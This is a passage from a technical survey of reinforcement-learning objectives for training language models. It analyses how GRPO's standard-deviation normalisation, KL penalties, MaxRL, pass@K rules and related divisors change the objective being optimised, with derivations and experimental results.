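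Dividing by the standard deviation can have much less effect on the update's direction in large groups. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a reward that gives each answer the share of the other answers in its group that agree with it. With groups of 64, the average updates with and without the division pointed in almost the same direction (cosine at least 0.998).

### One divisor for the whole batch

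When all the questions in a batch share one divisor, as in many implementations of PPO and in *REINFORCE++* (2025), they keep equal weight and the objective remains the average of p. In the earlier example with questions A and B, a batch split evenly between them has a standard deviation of 0.42 after the trainer subtracts each question's mean. Dividing by it changes A's contribution from 1 to 2.36 and B's from −0.7 to −1.65. The sum stays positive, so the average of p still rises.

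The divisor changes from step to step. If the model learns to solve nearly all the questions, the standard deviation falls and the multiplier grows, but this acts like a change in the learning rate. This is only approximate for small batches, where a single question can noticeably change the divisor. *REINFORCE++* notes that the resulting bias vanishes as the batch grows.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two versions of the method, which subtract either the batch mean or each group's own mean before dividing. In both, the objective is still the average of p when the batch is large.

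The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes both REINFORCE++ and GDPO as "two-step normalization", but their first steps differ. The version of REINFORCE++ with a group baseline only subtracts the group mean, while GDPO also divides by the group standard deviation. That division changes the relative weights of the questions, and a later division for the whole batch cannot undo the change. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, cites the extra weight this division puts on easy and hard questions as the reason for normalising within minibatches instead of groups.

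The optimiser can also cancel a factor common to all gradients. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient doubles, both quantities double and the step stays the same, apart from a small constant's effect. A constant factor such as (G−1)/G therefore makes almost no difference. Adam also removes much of the increase in step size that GRPO has over the mean-centred rule.

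Gradient clipping shortens the gradient of the whole batch to a set limit when its length exceeds that limit. Scaling the gradient by a common factor has no effect if its length is above the limit both before and after scaling, because clipping reduces it to the same length either way.

Adam and gradient clipping don't remove a factor that differs between questions, because the trainer adds up the questions' gradients before applying either one. For questions A and B, dividing by each question's own standard deviation made the total negative. They can change the size of that total but not its sign.

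### Reused samples, clipping and length

The derivation assumes that the trainer samples new answers for every update. Many trainers instead make several updates with each batch, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model. The probability ratios in GRPO's formula correct for this.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the large-group average of the advantages multiplied by these ratios, without clipping. For right-or-wrong rewards it is

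(p − p₀)/√(p₀(1−p₀)),

where p₀ is the older model's success probability. As a function of p this is a straight line, with the same slope at p₀ as the arcsine. Many updates with one batch would follow the line and keep the weight fixed. Starting from p₀ = 0.05, for instance, the weight would stay at 4.59 even if p reached 0.5, where the arcsine's weight is 2.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues say that their analysis is accurate for one update per batch and only an approximation for more.

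PPO-style clipping acts on the probability ratios, unlike gradient clipping. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a right answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a wrong one once its ratio falls below 0.8. GRPO applies these limits to each token separately. At the first update with a new batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Gao and colleagues use this to prove that, with small enough steps, the average update is zero at exactly the same points with clipping as without it.

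They also simulated a model that chooses among four answers. When they calculated the averages exactly, clipping affected at least 54% of samples early in training, but every run ended at the same point as it did without clipping. With batches of 256 sampled answers, using each batch eight times shifted the final probabilities by up to 0.074 in total, compared with 0.008 when they used each batch once. Clipping and reuse thus mainly change the path of training, which still matters if training stops early.

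The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. This factor varies between answers to the same question, so it can change the direction of the update as well as its size. The formula reinforces short correct answers more than long ones and penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. The average update is then generally no longer a multiple of ∇p, so the arcsine result does not apply. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave this term out of their analysis.

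### The drift penalty

GRPO's full objective subtracts β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before training. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies this case without PPO-style clipping. He assumes that training proceeds in rounds, and that each round finds the best possible policy while keeping the advantages fixed at their values for the previous round's success probability, p_(n−1). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers. The solution is

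π_n(y) = π_ref(y) exp(A(y)/β) / Z,

where A(y) is the answer's advantage and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. All right answers grow by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were in the reference model.

Adding up the right answers gives a recursion for the success probability. It is simplest in log-odds:

log(p_n/(1−p_n)) = log(p_ref/(1−p_ref)) + 1/(β√(p_(n−1)(1−p_(n−1)))).

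The last term is the arcsine's difficulty weight divided by β. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the root to keep the recursion continuous at 0 and 1.) At a fixed point, a value of p that the recursion leaves unchanged, the expression 2·arcsin(√p) minus β times the penalty has zero slope, so the arcsine remains part of the objective.

The last term is positive, so every fixed point is above p_ref unless p_ref is 0 or 1. Mroueh concludes that GRPO amplifies the model's success. This is not a reason to prefer dividing by σ, however, because under the mean-centred rule the last term would be 1/β. The success probability would then also end above p_ref, and would get there in one round.

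The guarantee also does not ensure that the recursion settles. Leaving out the small constant, Mroueh's condition for convergence near a fixed point p* is

β > |2p* − 1| / (2√(p*(1−p*))).

With p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, the success probability p jumps to 0.36, falls to 0.0015 and then rises to 0.15. It swings because a low p gives a large weight in the next round and a higher p gives a small one.

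Mroueh tested the theory by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%. At this β the last term is at least about 20, so one full round would multiply the odds of a right answer by hundreds of millions. Even a question with p_ref = 0.001 would end up with a success probability very close to 1. The measured rise was much smaller, so real training can stop far short of the predicted fixed point. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors.

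A 2026 conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also compares variants that mainly follow the most recent model. If the penalty measures drift from the previous round's model instead of the original one, the last term adds to the log-odds every round, and p keeps rising towards 1.

Mroueh uses the exact KL divergence, but GRPO uses an estimate of it from sampled answers. Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of this estimate, with the samples held fixed, corresponds to a KL divergence with the two models swapped, which averages over the reference model's answers. With large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, training then settles where

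p − p_ref = √(p(1−p))/β.

The solution is at least 1/(1+β²) for any p_ref above 0. The direction of the penalty can therefore matter a lot for hard questions. With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.001, the arcsine minus Mroueh's penalty is highest at p = 0.061, while the arcsine minus the swapped penalty is highest at p = 0.50. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in the training library TRL, the solution is at least 0.998. The penalty then barely limits the final success probability, although it can still slow training.

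Vojnovic and Yun also point out that dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect on where training settles as multiplying β by σ. At p = 0.01, the penalty is therefore only a fifth as strong relative to the reward as it is at p = 0.5. Without the division, the penalty's relative strength would be the same for every question.

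## Other divisors and the objectives they imply

With binary rewards and large groups, dividing the mean-centred advantage by any function d of the group's fraction of correct answers, p̂, multiplies ∇p by 1/d(p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The update is then gradient ascent on the integral of 1/d(p), so each divisor implies its own objective. Methods aimed at pass@k fit the same pattern, although they are usually written with multipliers instead of divisors.

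In the table, P is pass@K, K is the number of attempts, and k is still the number of right answers in a group. The last column gives the weights at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, each relative to the weight at p = 0.5, with K = 4.

| Divisor | Advantage (right / wrong) | w(p) | h(p) | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1−p̂ / −p̂ | 1 | p | 1 / 1 |
| Standard deviation | √((1−p̂)/p̂) / −√(p̂/(1−p̂)) | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 2.3 / 2.3 |
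| Mean | (1−p̂)/p̂ / −1 | 1/p | log p | 10 / 0.53 |
| Variance | 1/p̂ / −1/(1−p̂) | 1/(p(1−p)) | log(p/(1−p)) | 5.3 / 5.3 |
| pass@K, direct | K(1−p̂)^K / −Kp̂(1−p̂)^(K−1) | K(1−p)^(K−1) | P | 6.9 / 0.001 |
| pass@K, standardised | √((1−P̂)/P̂) / −(p̂/(1−p̂))√((1−P̂)/P̂) | (1−p)^(K/2−1)/√P | (2/K)·arcsin(√P) | 4.3 / 0.10 |

Without a divisor, a gain in p counts equally on every question. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions with p near 0 or 1. Dividing by the mean favours only hard questions, because on the resulting logarithmic scale a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%. The two pass@K rows also favour hard questions and give very little weight to questions the model nearly always solves.

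Dividing by the variance gives the log-odds as the objective, as Davis and Recht note. Like the arcsine, it treats p near 0 and p near 1 alike, but it is steeper towards both ends and has no maximum. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. The mean-centred update from a mixed group is σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋), so dividing by σ² leaves the average score of the right answers minus the average score of the wrong ones, however many there are of each. Dai and colleagues arrived at the same rule, up to a constant, by making the absolute advantages add up to the same total in every mixed group. In groups of eight, the weight is 8 near p = 0 and 3.97 at p = 0.5, so finite groups keep the weight bounded for this objective too.

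In BNPO (Beta Normalization Policy Optimization), Xiao and colleagues (2025) generalised the divisor to the density of a beta distribution, which is p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1) apart from a constant. Setting a = b = 1 gives no divisor, a = b = 3/2 gives the standard deviation, and a = b = 2 gives the variance. When a and b are both below 2, one over the density is proportional to another beta density. Davis and Recht point out that the implied objective is then the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. For example, the arcsine objective divided by π is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2.

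### Training on right answers only

Rejection sampling followed by ordinary supervised training leads to the log p objective without an explicit choice of divisor. The trainer samples answers to a question until B of them are right, discards the wrong ones, and averages the scores (gradients of log-probability) of the rest. The expected score of a right answer is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p, so the average update follows that gradient exactly.

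The only difference from REINFORCE without a baseline is that this estimator divides the sum of the scores by the number of correct answers instead of the number sampled. This changes the objective from p to log p.

To collect B right answers, the exact version needs B/p answers on average, or a hundred for each right answer at p = 0.01, and it never finishes on a question the model cannot solve. An approximate version samples a fixed number G of answers, averages over the right ones, and skips the question if there are none. Davis and Recht derived the objective of this version and found it close to log p, with the gap shrinking as G grows.

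### MaxRL and the truncated logarithm

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) build a training method, MaxRL, on the fixed-G version and explain its objective in terms of pass@K. Their starting point is the power series of the logarithm:

log p = −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 − (1−p)³/3 − …

Since (1−p)^K is 1 − pass@K, taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

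The first term alone is the gradient of the plain success probability. Stopping the sum after T terms gives an objective between p and log p. Since the slope of pass@K is K(1−p)^(K−1), each term contributes (1−p)^(K−1) to the weight, and the geometric series adds up to

w_T(p) = (1 − (1−p)^T)/p.

The fixed-G estimator has exactly this weight with T = G. A group contains at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1−p)^G. When it does, the average score of its right answers has mean ∇p/p; otherwise the update is zero. The expected update is the product of this probability and this mean, which is w_G(p) ∇p.

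Each extra sample in MaxRL therefore adds another pass@K term to the objective, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise around a fixed gradient. At p = 0.01, the weight is 7.7 with 8 samples, 14.9 with 16 and 72 with 128, compared with 100 for the full logarithm. GRPO's finite-group objective also changes with G, but it approaches the arcsine as G grows. MaxRL's weight never exceeds G, and when p is far below 1/G, the method acts like REINFORCE with a learning rate G times as large.

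To reduce noise, Tajwar and colleagues subtract the average score of the whole group, which turns the advantage into (R − p̂)/p̂. In code, this replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's denominator with the mean. They also skip groups with no right answers, which removes the last term from the sum. The average score is zero over all groups, but −∇p/(1−p) over groups that are entirely wrong. The remaining groups therefore contribute (1−p)^(G−1) ∇p to the expected value of the subtracted part. This equals the last term, so the practical method has T = G−1.

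With two samples per question, MaxRL has T = 1 and maximises the plain success probability. It is then identical to GRPO, since both give the right answer +1 and the wrong one −1. With eight samples, MaxRL's weight falls from 7 near p = 0 to 1.98 at p = 0.5 and 1 near p = 1, whereas GRPO's weights at the same points are 2.65, 1.86 and 2.65.

### What MaxRL achieved

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the true log p is available for comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on ImageNet, sampled class labels from it, and rewarded the correct label. The untrained network guesses right about once in a thousand attempts. REINFORCE with a baseline made no real progress. MaxRL improved as the number of samples grew, and with 1,024 or more per image it performed about as well as ordinary cross-entropy training, which maximises log p directly. GRPO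 also improved but remained behind. The same learning rate, out of eight tested, worked well for all the objectives, so a poor choice of learning rate does not fully explain REINFORCE's failure.

The next two tests used small models and a lot of training. In one, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve 17×17 mazes, using a million different training mazes. In the other, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct trained for up to 50 passes over the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Both used 128 answers per question. The baselines included PKPO, which maximises pass@K directly, with K = 16.

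| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL's gain is modest at pass@1 and very large at pass@1024. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30, so a short training run could have favoured the other methods. On the mazes, in a separate run with larger batches, MaxRL with 4 answers per maze beat RLOO with 128.

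The largest test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@K was also higher than that of both the GRPO model and the base model.

The headline figure of "up to 20×" from these runs compares how many answers the two trained models must generate to reach the same pass@K, assuming that a perfect checker then picks out a correct answer. It does not measure training speed or single-attempt accuracy. The ratio ranged from 2.3 to 19.2 on the four main benchmarks and reached 20.5 on one of four additional ones. Such a checker exists for formal proofs and, approximately, for programs with good tests, but someone who wants the answer to an ordinary mathematics question does not have one.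 They can instead generate many answers and take the most common. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model solved eight of the thirty problems on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), or 26.7%, while the GRPO model solved seven, or 23.3%.

Tajwar and colleagues also tried the objective √p, one of the functions that Xiong and colleagues had considered. Its weight grows like 1/√p on hard questions, as the arcsine's does, but does not rise again on easy ones. MaxRL beat √p by about 20 percentage points at pass@2048 on GSM8K, so dropping the arcsine's extra weight on easy questions cannot account for all of MaxRL's advantage. Its stronger weight on hard questions probably matters as well.

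### Whether likelihood is the principled goal

Tajwar and colleagues claim good results for log p and also offer a theoretical argument for it. If a mathematics problem has one reference answer, p is the probability that the model ends up giving it, whatever reasoning comes before. The sum of log p over the training questions is then the log-likelihood of the reference answers, which supervised learning maximises. Supervised learning cannot be applied directly because the model first samples its reasoning, and this sampling is not differentiable. On this account, people turned to reinforcement learning to get round the obstacle and unnecessarily changed the objective in the process.

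Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the plain success probability. They object that maximising log p can't naturally be interpreted as maximum likelihood unless a question has only one correct response. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as a response. A mathematics problem has countless correct texts but usually one correct final answer, and the likelihood in question is that of the final answer. The objection is stronger for programming, where many different programs pass the tests and no data set records one of them as the observed outcome.

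*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that the classical theorems on maximum likelihood assume a fixed population generates the data, whereas here the model generates its own training data and changes as it learns. This is true of the sampled answers, but the questions and reference answers stay fixed.

A simpler objection is that those theorems are about recovering a distribution. If every question has one right answer, that distribution puts all its probability on the right answer, which is also the optimum for any other increasing h. When a model falls short of this optimum, maximum likelihood still leads to a compromise, but someone who asks each question once would prefer the highest average p.

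The experiments support log p better than the principle does. MaxRL beat two other methods on the metrics they were trained to maximise. At pass@1 on GSM8K, it scored 33.2%, against 27.5% for RLOO. At pass@16, it scored 60.3%, against 53.6% for PKPO. The logarithm seems to help because it speeds up learning on hard questions, as it did in the one-parameter model, and this advantage can outweigh the mismatch between the training objective and the final test.

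### From a chosen objective to an update

A designer who has settled on some h can use the recipe of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, A_i = h′(p̂)(R_i − p̂), which is exact for large groups but biased in small ones. The weight that the recipe really produces is

E[h′(p̂) p̂(1−p̂)]/(p(1−p)),

where silent groups count as zero.

Take pass@2 as an example. Here h(p) = 1 − (1−p)² and h′(p) = 2(1−p), so the recipe gives A_i = 2(1−p̂)(R_i − p̂). Working out the expectation for groups of G gives

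w(p) = ((G−1)/G) × [(1 − 2/G) × 2(1−p) + 2/G].

The first term in the brackets is a share of the slope of pass@2, and the second is a share of the slope of p. With groups of eight, the recipe therefore maximises three quarters of pass@2 plus one quarter of pass@1. With groups of sixteen, the shares are seven eighths and one eighth. For a question the model almost always solves, the weight should be close to zero, but in groups of eight it stays at about 0.22.

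Davis and Recht describe a correction. Let s be the number of right answers among the other G−1, and let c_s be the amount by which the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one. As with GRPO, the weight is a Bernstein polynomial with coefficients c_0 to c_(G−1), so the designer can choose the coefficients to fit h′. When h is a polynomial of degree G or less, some choice fits exactly. For other smooth functions, setting c_s = h′(s/(G−1)) gives an approximation whose error shrinks as G grows, like 1/G if h is smooth enough.

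For pass@2 with groups of eight, the coefficients are c_s = 2(1 − s/7). One way to obtain them is to replace p̂ throughout the recipe with the success rate of the other seven answers:

A_i = 2(1 − s/7)(R_i − s/7).

| Right answers in the group | Plain recipe (right / wrong) | Corrected (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1.53 / −0.22 | 2.00 / −0.24 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.65 / −0.49 |
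| 7 of 8 | 0.03 / −0.22 | 0.04 / 0 |

The corrected advantages no longer sum to zero within a group, but their average update is exactly the gradient of pass@2. The change is most visible in the last row, where one answer is wrong and seven are right. A second attempt would have succeeded anyway, so the corrected rule gives the wrong answer zero advantage. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive the same estimator by differentiating pass@K and estimating each factor from the other answers.

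With a fixed number of samples G, no correction can make the objective exactly log p or the arcsine. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, proves that if the coefficient on the correct answers depends only on how many there are, the weight is always a polynomial in p of degree at most G−1. The two objectives need weights of 1/p and 1/√(p(1−p)), which are not polynomials. Rejection sampling avoids this limit only because its number of samples is not fixed.

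### The power family

Zheng places the success probability and the logarithm on one scale, with weight

w(p) = p^(−γ).

Setting γ = 0 gives p and γ = 1 gives log p. At γ = 1/2 the objective is 2√p, and values above 1 favour hard questions even more than the logarithm does. For each γ and each group size, Zheng truncates the objective in the same way as MaxRL and finds an estimator that matches the truncated version exactly. The update is the average score of the right answers times a factor that depends on their number k:

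α_k = Γ(G+γ) Γ(k+1) / (Γ(G+1) Γ(k+γ)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The factor shows how a trainer responds to a rare success. When one answer in a group of eight is right, the factor is 0.125 for γ = 0, 0.39 for γ = 1/2, 1 for γ = 1 and 4.5 for γ = 2. When all eight are right, it is 1 for all four values of γ. Scarcity of right answers therefore shrinks the update if γ is below 1, the value for MaxRL, and enlarges it if γ is above 1.

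Zheng argues that neither end of the scale, nor the logarithm, is best in general. Comparing values of γ at the same learning rate is misleading, because a larger γ also means larger steps. The analysis therefore compares steps of equal length, assuming that the gradients of different questions are perpendicular. The improvement per unit of length is then

Σ v′(p) w(p) ℓ / √(Σ w(p)² ℓ),

where the sums run over questions, v(p) is the value that the evaluation metric gives to a success probability p, and ℓ is the squared length of ∇p. A large weight is wasted on a question whose p hardly responds, or whose improvement the metric hardly counts.

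A quantity rises fastest along its own gradient, so this criterion is always highest when w(p) is proportional to v′(p), whatever the questions. For pass@1 the best member of the family is therefore always γ = 0, which limits the criterion's use. Suppose one question has p = 0.05 and another p = 0.5, each with its own logistic parameter. For a step of fixed length, the logarithm's weight raises average p 62% as much as a constant weight does, and the arcsine's raises it 98% as much. Yet MaxRL did best at pass@1 in long training runs. The criterion measures only the next step, so it omits the later gains from bringing a hard question to the point where it starts to improve quickly.

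A larger γ also increases the variance of the update, which comes from the random number of right answers and the differences between those answers. Both sources grow faster with γ on hard questions, where a large step may depend on a single lucky answer. Zheng proposes choosing the γ that maximises the improvement per unit of length minus a penalty for noise, and choosing it again as training proceeds. The best value then depends on the metric, the mix of questions and the number of samples.

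### Objectives for several attempts

Some people who train models care about pass@K itself, because they plan to generate many answers and check them. The direct weight, K(1−p)^(K−1), is K times the probability that the K−1 other attempts all fail, which is the only case where a better chance of success on one attempt helps.

Z. Chen and colleagues started from GRPO instead. They treated K answers as a single unit that earns a reward of 1 if any of them is right, and standardised the rewards of these units. Thrampoulidis and colleagues simplified the resulting advantages to the ones in the last row of the opening table. Both kinds of answer get GRPO's advantage times the same factor, so the general rule for weighting right and wrong answers applies and gives

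h′(p) = √((1−P)/P)/(1−p) = (1−p)^(K/2−1)/√P.

This is the slope of (2/K)·arcsin(√P). Each unit's reward is binary with success probability P, so dividing by its standard deviation again gives an arcsine objective, this time in pass@K. For small p, P is about Kp and the weight grows like 1/√p, as GRPO's does. As p approaches 1, the weight falls to zero if K is greater than 2.

In a finite group, the estimate P̂ is the chance that K answers drawn without replacement include a right one. It equals 1 whenever the group has fewer than K wrong answers, and the update then vanishes. With K = 4 and groups of eight, five right answers are enough to silence a group. Z. Chen and colleagues therefore mixed the new advantages with GRPO's own, leaning towards the new ones as p̂ rises. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that unless K is small relative to the group, the mixture is nearly the same as multiplying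 GRPO's advantages by 1−p̂. They call this simpler rule skew-R. Its objective with large groups is

h(p) = arcsin(√p) + √(p(1−p)).

The first term is half of GRPO's objective. The second is the standard deviation of the marks, which is highest at p = 1/2. It has been interpreted as a regulariser, a term that discourages the model from fitting the training questions too closely. Because it falls as p rises from 1/2 to 1, skew-R slows the last stretch of learning on each question, but the sum is still highest at p = 1. Kimi 1.5 was trained with a similar rule, which chose questions with probability proportional to 1−p̂.

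Whether the function contains a regulariser is a matter of interpretation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show that applying GRPO's advantages to direct pass@2 training gives the same function, and under that reading it has no extra term. In another version, they add λ times the entropy of the marks, −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p), to the arcsine. When λ is above about 1.5, the best value of p is below 1, so maximising this objective can mean less than perfect accuracy on the training questions.

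Their experiments are small. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 40 steps with groups of eight and averaged the results over two years of the AIME and a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Skew-R scored 20.5% at pass@1 and 74.4% at pass@256, against 21.3% and 72.5% for GRPO. The difference at pass@256 comes from Skew-R solving two more problems than GRPO on the 2024 AIME, one fewer on the 2025 AIME and one more on the AMC set.

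A second test, on arithmetic questions of the form a × b + c × d, compared rules that share an objective in the large-group limit. When training targeted pass@2 with groups of eight, a rule with unbiased estimates of the extra pass@2 factor did better than skew-R at most values of K. When training targeted pass@3, the biased version of the rule did better at larger K. So the large-group objective does not determine which rule works best with eight samples.

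### Weights that depend on the other questions

All these objectives apply one fixed function to each question and average the results. CurveRL, a method by Sun and colleagues, instead sets each question's weight based on its rank among the current success rates and on how many other questions have similar rates. A question with p = 0.3 may be one of the easiest early in training and one of the hardest later, so its weight can change even if its p does not.

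Such a rule can still have an objective. Sun and colleagues choose a measure of how good the success rates are as a whole, and set each question's weight to the derivative of that measure with respect to the question's p. The update is then the gradient of the measure, and the measure need not be an average of h(p) for any h. They report a better trade-off between pass@1 and pass@K than with GRPO and other baselines. Someone still has to decide what to value when choosing the measure.

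### Graded rewards

Dividing by the mean also gives an objective when rewards include partial marks, whereas dividing by the standard deviation generally does not. If μ is the mean reward on a question, the average update with large groups is ∇μ/μ, the gradient of log μ. This works because the divisor depends on the parameters only through μ, which is generally not true of the standard deviation when rewards include partial marks.

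Tajwar and colleagues tested this on mazes in which shorter paths earned higher rewards between 0 and 1. With 16 answers per maze, MaxRL scored well above GRPO on both average reward and the best reward out of 32 attempts.

Dividing by the mean requires rewards that are never negative and have a positive mean. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing, but adding 1 to binary rewards changes the objective from log p to log(1+p), whose weight varies only between 1 and 1/2. The designer therefore has to choose where zero is on the reward scale, which makes no difference when dividing by the standard deviation.

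## Whether dividing by the standard deviation improves training

Dividing by σ changes the objective, but training on the changed objective might still produce a higher average success rate than training on the original. Published results differ. In one set of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. With a larger model on questions it mostly solved already, dividing made no measurable difference, and in a short run with a third model, training without the division gave slightly better results. With groups of eight, a large effect is unlikely because the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 0.5/0.331, or about 1.5.

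### The curvature argument

A gradient gives the uphill direction only at the current parameters. How far a trainer can safely follow it depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. If an objective's curvature is at most L, moving by 1/L times the gradient raises the objective by at least |∇|²/(2L). Higher curvature therefore requires shorter steps. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that a question's reward variance limits its curvature, so dividing by the standard deviation σ lengthens the steps for low-variance questions, where longer steps are safe.

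The proof uses a simplified model. Each question has a finite list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right. The policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer with fixed feature vector x has probability proportional to exp(x·θ), where θ is the policy's parameter vector. At each step, the trainer picks a question at random and follows its exact gradient, so there is no noise from sampling answers.

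Differentiating p twice in this model gives

∇²p = p(1−p) × [C₊ − C₋ + (1−2p) d dᵀ],

where C₊ and C₋ are the covariance matrices of the features among right and wrong answers, and d is the difference between their average features. The sizes of the feature vectors limit the bracket, so the curvature is at most a constant times p(1−p). The formula holds for any number of right answers, so the assumption of a single one is not essential to this step. The paper's own bound is 4X²p(1−p), where X is the largest norm of any question's matrix of features.

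This bound applies at a single point, but p changes during a step. The paper shows that within a distance σ/X of the current parameters, the curvature stays below 2.5X²σ. With a learning rate of 0.4/X², GRPO's step stays within that region and multiplies the gradient by 0.4/(X²σ), which is one over the curvature bound. The step therefore raises p by at least |∇p|²/(5X²σ). Without the division, one step size has to be safe for every question, including those at p = 0.5, and the guaranteed gain is |∇p|²/(2X²). GRPO's guaranteed gain is larger when σ is below 0.4, which means p is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

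The theorem follows from adding up these gains. Since p cannot rise above 1, the gradient must become small at some point. With n questions and a starting success probability p₀, the smallest expected squared gradient of a question over T steps is at most

without division: 2n(1−p₀)X²/T
with division: 2n(1−p₀)X²/T × 2.5σ̄,

where σ̄ is the question's average standard deviation over the run. Averaged over questions, dividing gives the better guarantee if the mean standard deviation is below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet. Success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean standard deviation of π/8, or 0.393, and a training set with many solved or hopeless questions has a lower one. In the paper's own runs, 2.5 times the mean ended between 0.28 and 0.47.

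The theorem also assumes that the features of different questions are perpendicular, so a step on one question leaves the others unchanged. This rules out conflicts like the one between questions A and B, where dividing by σ lowered the average of p. The theorem therefore describes speed and doesn't address trade-offs between questions. In the paper, gradients were nearly perpendicular early in training but became increasingly coupled later.

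Even if the argument is accepted, it does not favour the standard deviation in particular. The curvature bound is proportional to p(1−p), which suggests dividing by the variance. The same lemmas imply that moving by the gradient divided by 8X²p(1−p) is also safe, and that it guarantees more progress than GRPO's step when p is below about 0.16 or above 0.84. At p = 0.05, the guaranteed progress is about 1.7 times as large.

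An upper bound on curvature may also be a poor guide to the curvature itself. In the one-parameter logistic model, the second derivative of p is p(1−p)(1−2p), which is zero at p = 0.5, where the bound is highest. The paper reports a correlation of 0.41 between a question's reward variance and an estimate of its curvature, but the estimate comes from the Fisher information, the average squared score. In the logistic model, the Fisher information equals the reward variance, p(1−p), whatever the curvature of p, so the correlation is weak evidence for the claim.

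Finally, the gradient vanishes as p approaches 0 as well as when it approaches 1, so a small gradient does not mean that the model has learned to solve the question. A question that stays at one success in a thousand attempts also satisfies the theorem.

### The noise argument

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, make a case against the division. They train language models as agents that act over several turns. Their argument concerns noisy rewards, where the same behaviour can earn different amounts. Suppose that the reward for a given answer has noise with variance ν², and let v be the total variance of the rewards on the question. If the trainer divides advantages by √v, the variance of the gradient estimate from G answers is at least

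(ν²/v) × E[|s|²]/G.

Because v is in the denominator, Wang and colleagues conclude that the division amplifies noise on questions with low reward variance.

If the checker always gives the same answer the same mark, ν² is zero and the lower bound is trivial, as they acknowledge. If the marks are noisy, the noise is part of the total variance v, so ν²/v cannot exceed 1 and the bound cannot grow without limit. Dividing by the standard deviation also multiplies both a question's average gradient and its noise by 1/√v. With large groups, it therefore leaves each question's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged and only changes how much a noisy question counts relative to the rest of the batch.

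That second effect is real even with a perfect checker, because a small sample of answers is noisy in itself. The logistic model gives an idea of its size. With groups of eight, the ratio of the average update to its standard deviation is as follows:

| Batch | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| One question at p = 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| One question at p = 0.5 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| One of each | 3.5 | 3.3 |

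Dividing by σ slightly improves the ratio for a single question, because σ varies less from group to group than σ² does. For the pair, it makes the ratio about 7% worse because it gives the noisier question more weight. A batch about 15% larger would make up for the loss.

Another finding by Wang and colleagues supports dividing by σ. They measured the gradients from the entropy bonus (a term that rewards varied output) and the drift penalty, and found them about equally large on all questions, whereas the reward gradient shrinks as the reward variance falls. These extra terms therefore dominate on low-variance questions. Wang and colleagues attribute what they call template collapse to this dominance. In template collapse, a model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the question. If they are right, dividing by σ should help to prevent the collapse, because it strengthens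 the reward gradient on low-variance questions whose groups are not silent.

### Equal learning rates, unequal steps

Removing the division also shrinks the update by a factor of two to three with groups of eight. Two runs with the same learning rate may therefore differ because one takes longer steps, even if its objective is no better. Zheng argues, in the work on the power family, that a fair comparison needs runs calibrated to take steps of equal length.

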